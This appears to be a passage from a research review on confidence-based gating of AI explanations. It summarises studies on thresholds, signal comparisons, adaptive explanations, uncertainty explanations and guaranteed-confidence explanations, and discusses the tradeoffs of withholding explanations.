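3. The system compares the estimate with a threshold. The developer sets the threshold in advance on held-out cases, which played no part in training and whose explanations someone has judged.
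4. If confidence reaches the threshold, the user sees the usual explanation.
5. If it doesn't, the system gives a different kind of explanation or declines to explain.

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to choose such a threshold. The share of cases below it can match either the share that people have time to handle or the share of poor explanations in the training data. In the first approach, a bank whose staff can review one in five applications would set the threshold so that 20% fall below it.

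### What a gate gains and what it costs

As an illustration, suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions, and an explanation counts as sound if it passes the developer's chosen test, such as one for faithfulness.

| | Decisions | Sound explanations | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 800 | 680 | 85% |
| Uncertain | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| All | 1,000 | 790 | 79% |

If the system explains only its confident decisions, the share of sound explanations rises from 79% to 85%, but 20% of the decisions go unexplained. This rule withholds 90 unsound explanations and 110 sound ones, and users still receive 120 unsound explanations.

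The gain is the share of explanations withheld, $w$, times the difference in soundness between the two groups:

$$\text{gain} = w\,(s_{\text{confident}} - s_{\text{uncertain}})$$

In the example, this is 0.2 × 30 points, or 6 points. If 79% of the explanations were sound in both groups, the gain would be zero, and 200 people would still get no explanation. If 75% were sound for confident decisions and 95% for uncertain ones, the overall share of sound explanations would again be 79%, but the gate would lower it to 75%.

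The developer has to judge a sample of explanations to find out which situation applies. With 50 explanations from each side of the threshold, the measured difference has a standard error of about 9 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 30 points but not a gap of 10.

### Whether confidence picks out the good explanations

Stradiotti and colleagues tested confidence as a way to filter out poor SHAP explanations, and compared it with REX, a classifier they trained to recognise such explanations. On five datasets, they counted an explanation as good if it was faithful, stable and plausible, using simple rules instead of expert judgements to assess plausibility. In a separate study, people judged explanations of a model that predicts whether a football shot will become a goal. The table shows how well each method ranked good explanations above poor ones in four of these tests, where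 50% is chance.

| Task | Confidence | REX |
|---|---|---|
| Need for breast cancer surgery (synthetic records) | 62% | 67% |
| Income (Adult) | 58% | 94% |
| Asleep or awake, from brain recordings | 24% | 77% |
| Football shots, rated by people | 46% | 64% |

On the sleep data, confidence tended to rank worse explanations above better ones, so a confidence gate would have withheld mostly explanations that should have been shown. Reversing the ranking would have given a discrimination of 76%, almost as good as REX, but a developer would have to judge explanations to discover that it needed reversing.

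In the football study, five people rated each of 1,050 explanations, and explanations with an average rating below 3 out of 5 counted as poor. The model's confidence predicted which explanations were poor no better than chance. The ratings measure whether an explanation looks right to people, so confidence could still be related to how faithful that model's explanations are.

Some of REX's advantage on the simulated datasets arises because its inputs include measures of faithfulness and stability that the researchers also used to derive part of the quality labels. With real ratings, its discrimination was only 64%.

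Confidence can fail as a filter when a model relies on a shortcut, such as a background detail that happens to occur with the right answer. The model may then be confident and correct, while its explanation seems absurd to an expert. The explanation may still be faithful, and it would alert the expert to a fault in the model. A system that withholds implausible explanations could hide the fault unless someone examines the withheld cases.

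A limited literature search found no experiment that used confidence to decide whether to show a language model's own explanations and measured the effect. The closest evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues, who asked 18 models to state high, medium or low confidence with each explanation. The table shows how well observers then predicted the model's decision on a changed case.

| Stated confidence | Share of tests | Observer's accuracy without explanation | Observer's accuracy with explanation | Model's own accuracy |
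|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 67.4% | 79.4% | 57.3% |
| Medium | 58% | 68.6% | 78.8% | 58.1% |
| Low | 2% | 59.4% | 63.9% | 67.8% |

Explanations helped least when the model's stated confidence was low. Stated confidence was therefore some indication of how useful an explanation was, even though the low-confidence answers were right more often than the others.

Using confidence to decide which explanations to show would still gain little on these figures. Explanations improved the observers' accuracy by an average of 10.8 points. Withholding the low-confidence ones would raise this average to only 10.9, because stated confidence is so rarely low. Showing only the high-confidence ones would raise it to 11.9 but leave 60% of the decisions unexplained.

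Models varied widely around this average. For all eight commercial models, high-confidence explanations helped more than medium-confidence ones. The improvement for Gemini 3 Pro was 13.3 points at high confidence and 4.7 at medium. For five of the ten open models, medium-confidence explanations helped more. Mayne and colleagues also pooled seven datasets, so part of the relationship between confidence and improvement could arise if models state high confidence more often on datasets where explanations help more.

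Another weakness of stated confidence is that the surrounding wording can change statements such as "I'm uncertain" even when the state of the task stays the same, as *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports. The paper recommends testing for this before relying on the signal, by adding a message irrelevant to the task, such as "calibration complete", and checking whether the stated confidence changes. If it does, an irrelevant line of text could affect when or how the system explains a decision.

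### Comparing signals through gated reasoning

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, compared four signals in a different kind of gate. The model first answers directly. If its confidence is below the threshold, it answers again with a chain of thought. The four signals were:

- the perplexity of the direct answer
- P(True), the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true or false
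- the margin
- verbal confidence, stated as a number between 0 and 1

They tested three models on seven datasets, covering common sense, general knowledge, mathematics, science and other reasoning. They fitted each threshold on 10% of the questions, aiming to use as few tokens as possible while keeping accuracy within one point of what the model achieved when it reasoned every time. The table shows how often the model still reasoned on the remaining questions.

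| Signal | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| P(True) | 96% | 74% | 91% |
| Margin | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Verbal confidence | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Perfect knowledge of which direct answers are wrong | 46% | 32% | 42% |

No signal was best for every model. Margin and perplexity worked for GPT-OSS-20B but did not reduce reasoning for the two Qwen models, whose scores on these signals were too close together to separate right answers from wrong ones. P(True) was the best signal for both Qwen models. Verbal confidence hardly reduced reasoning in any model.

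Where a signal worked, it was much better than choosing at random which questions to reason about. With the margin as the signal, GPT-OSS-20B was right 79.1% of the time, compared with about 72% if the same number of questions had been chosen at random. The saving in tokens was smaller than it appears from the table. GPT-OSS-20B skipped reasoning on 32% of questions but saved only 13% of the tokens, presumably because those questions would have needed little reasoning anyway.

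The perfect gate in the last row would also have been 4 to 5 points more accurate than reasoning every time, since reasoning sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Lewis-Lim and colleagues left out semantic entropy and other signals that require several samples, because they wanted methods that add little computation.

These results are only indirect evidence about explanations. A trigger for reasoning has to predict wrong direct answers, while an explanation gate has to predict poor explanations, which can also accompany right answers. Verbal confidence was the weakest trigger here, but in the data of Mayne and colleagues it was related to how useful explanations were, not to whether answers were correct.

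The two gates also differ in the consequences of a mistake. Unnecessary reasoning wastes some tokens, whereas unnecessarily withholding an explanation leaves a person without reasons. When confidence is low, the reasoning gate adds written reasoning, while the explanation gate removes the explanation. A system that used both would have to explain its confident answers afterwards, with no written reasoning to draw on.

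### Showing both sides when the model is unsure

When confidence is low, a system can show more explanation rather than withhold it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this idea, which they called adaptive explanation. Their system explained only the top answer when the model was confident, and the top two answers when it wasn't. In one case, the model wrongly classified a book review as positive with 62.7% confidence, and the screen highlighted both the most positive sentence and, as a counter-argument, the most negative one.

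Participants either judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that a person and the model together could do better than either alone. About 100 people took part in each condition. For the reviews, the threshold was the model's median confidence, about 89%.

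On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the model was right 84% of the time. People who saw the model's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the top answer were right 88% of the time. Adaptive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence alone on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written or selected the explanations.

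Adaptive explanations partly worked as intended, because participants agreed with the model less often when it was unsure. But someone who doubts a recommendation still has to find the right answer, and the second explanation may not have helped participants do that.

Another possible reason is that people who see a confidence score can decide for themselves when to accept the model's recommendation. For each set of reviews, the model was right on 24 of the 25 confident cases and 18 of the 25 uncertain ones. Someone who accepted every confident recommendation and judged the other beer reviews with people's usual unaided accuracy of 82% would be right 89% of the time. People who saw the confidence score without an explanation achieved the same accuracy. In a sample of written comments, 90 participants mentioned using the score, and 24 of them described a personal cut-off, such as 85%.

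The participants were crowd workers doing fairly simple tasks, so doctors or judges might respond differently. The study also never withheld an explanation, so it tested how to explain uncertain decisions but not whether to explain them.

Low confidence can also trigger a more careful calculation. *Selective Explanations* (2024) applies this to programs that learn to produce quick approximate explanations of another model. It estimates the uncertainty of each explanation, rather than of the decision, and combines uncertain explanations with a slower calculation based on random sampling. This improved the worst explanations in tests on two language models and on tabular data.

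### Explaining the doubt

A user might also want to know why the model is unsure. Chen, Du and Ji (2022), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, looked for the words that lower a model's confidence. In the simpler of their two methods, the contribution of word $i$ in text $x$ is

$$S_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without word } i)$$

where $f$ is the model's confidence in its chosen label. A negative contribution means that the model would be more confident without the word. In their example, a model correctly classed a text as positive with 69% confidence. Removing "dreadful" and "hard" raised this to 93%.

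They applied the idea to two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on film reviews, toxic comments and political tweets. Many words that lowered confidence in one label were strong evidence for the other. For example, "great" lowered confidence when the model classed a review as negative. Negations such as "not" also lowered confidence, although they were not among the main evidence for either label.

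In a user study, 71% of participants wanted to see the words that lower the model's confidence in addition to the usual explanation. Participants also judged whether removing these words would raise the model's confidence, and were right 60% to 90% of the time, depending on the model, dataset and method. The method selects words that lower confidence, so someone who always answered yes might also have done well.

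This kind of explanation suits decisions where the evidence conflicts. If a text contains almost no relevant information, the model may be just as unsure, but no particular word is causing the uncertainty. Higher confidence after a deletion also doesn't mean the answer is more likely to be right, because the deleted words may have been good evidence against it.

For sampled decisions, a system could report how often each outcome occurred and which reasons distinguish the outcomes. Suppose a model refuses a loan in 12 of 20 runs. It cites a short credit history in ten of the 12 refusals but in only two of the eight approvals. The system could then tell the applicant that the decision was close and that it depended mainly on how much weight the credit history received.

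If a model refuses in 60% of 20 runs, that share has a standard error of 11 points. A reason that appears mostly in the refusals may not have influenced them, so the system would have to test its influence by resampling, as Macar and colleagues did. Post-training can also make the split between refusing and not refusing look more decisive than the model's information justifies.

Models don't seem to report uncertainty in their decisions unprompted. Mayne and colleagues point out that a perfectly faithful explanation would include any such uncertainty, but they never saw one that did. Including it would make explanations only partly more faithful. In the Qwen 3 models they examined, inconsistent decisions accounted for 5% to 15% of the unfaithfulness, and most of the rest occurred where the model decided consistently.

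### Guaranteeing a minimum confidence

An explanation of one decision usually applies to other cases too. If a bank attributes an approval to an applicant's income and savings, other applicants with the same income and savings may expect approval. The model might approve them all but be close to refusing some.

Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, address this for boosted trees, which are models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They start from an existing kind of logic-based explanation. It lists a set of feature values that guarantees the same decision whatever the other features are, with no value that could be left out. For a positive decision, the lowest confidence covered by an explanation $E$ is

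$$c_{\min}(E) = \min_{x' \text{ matching } E} \frac{1}{1+e^{-S(x')}}$$

where $S(x')$ is the model's score for a case $x'$. Their method starts with all the feature values of the case and tries removing them one at a time. After each removal, a solver searches every possible value of the free features for the lowest confidence. If the result is still above the required level, the value stays out of the explanation. Otherwise it goes back in.

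In one example, a model assigned a 28-year-old to an income group with 98% confidence. The usual explanation had five features, including age and occupation, and guaranteed a confidence of only 51%. The new method produced an explanation with six features, which left out age and occupation, added marital status, working hours and capital losses, and guaranteed 89%.

The table shows the average cost for positive decisions at the strictest setting, where every covered case had to keep at least 75% of the original case's score.

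| Dataset (number of features) | Model's confidence | Usual explanation: guarantee | Usual explanation: length | Strict explanation: guarantee | Strict explanation: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (10) | 84% | 59% | 3.5 | 81% | 5.3 |
| Adult (14) | 87% | 58% | 4.9 | 84% | 6.7 |
| Mushroom (22) | 99% | 62% | 3.3 | 99% | 8.0 |
| Spambase (57) | 92% | 52% | 13.3 | 89% | 19.1 |

Chagas and colleagues call the increase in length modest because they measure it against the total number of features. The extra 5.9 features on Spambase are about 10% of the 57 available. But the explanation a person has to read is 44% longer, and explanations on Mushroom more than double in length. A stronger guarantee doesn't always need more features, since the method found a better explanation of the same length in 1% to 34% of cases, depending on the dataset and the class.

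This method has a built-in confidence threshold. Every case matches its own explanation, so the guarantee can never exceed the model's confidence in that case. If a bank required a guarantee of 80%, a decision made with 60% confidence would have no acceptable explanation.

The guarantee applies to the model's confidence, not its accuracy, so an overconfident model would produce guarantees that are too high. The solver may also consider combinations of values that no real person has, which can make explanations longer than necessary. Chagas and colleagues tested only boosted trees with two classes. A similar search over everything a user could write to a language model would be far harder.

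### Confident errors and people without an explanation

A confidence gate can't stop errors that a model makes with high confidence, including the wrong answers that some models repeat in every sample. In the results of Lewis-Lim and colleagues, about 15% of the direct answers that passed the gate were wrong for GPT-OSS-20B, 10% for Qwen3-32B and 24% for Qwen3-8B, even with the best signal for each model. An adaptive explanation may even make such errors harder to notice. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the one confident error in each set of reviews came with an explanation of the wrong answer but no counter-argument.

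Users may also take the presence of an explanation as proof that the decision is right. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation whether or not it was correct. When the model was wrong, explaining its top answer lowered people's accuracy on the beer reviews and the law school questions but raised it on the book reviews. A gate could strengthen this effect, because users might learn that explanations appear only when the model is confident. In the illustrative example, 15% of the explanations they saw would still be unsound.

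Bansal and colleagues suggest having the system sometimes argue against an answer even when it agrees with the user. They also suggest showing the recommendation only after the user has given an initial answer, which would encourage independent judgement but take more time.

A gate that withholds explanations when confidence is low may exclude the people who need them most. An applicant who was narrowly refused a loan has a strong reason to contest the decision, since a second run or a retrained model might have approved it. Stradiotti and colleagues note that legal or regulatory frameworks can require explanations. A gate may also affect some groups more than others. Cooper and colleagues found such a disparity with abstention, which affected men more often.

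Stradiotti and colleagues propose withholding both the decision and the explanation and passing the case to a person. In the illustrative example, reviewers would have to decide 200 cases in every 1,000. If they had time for only 50, the bank could tell the other 150 applicants how close the decision was and what counted on each side, instead of giving them no explanation.
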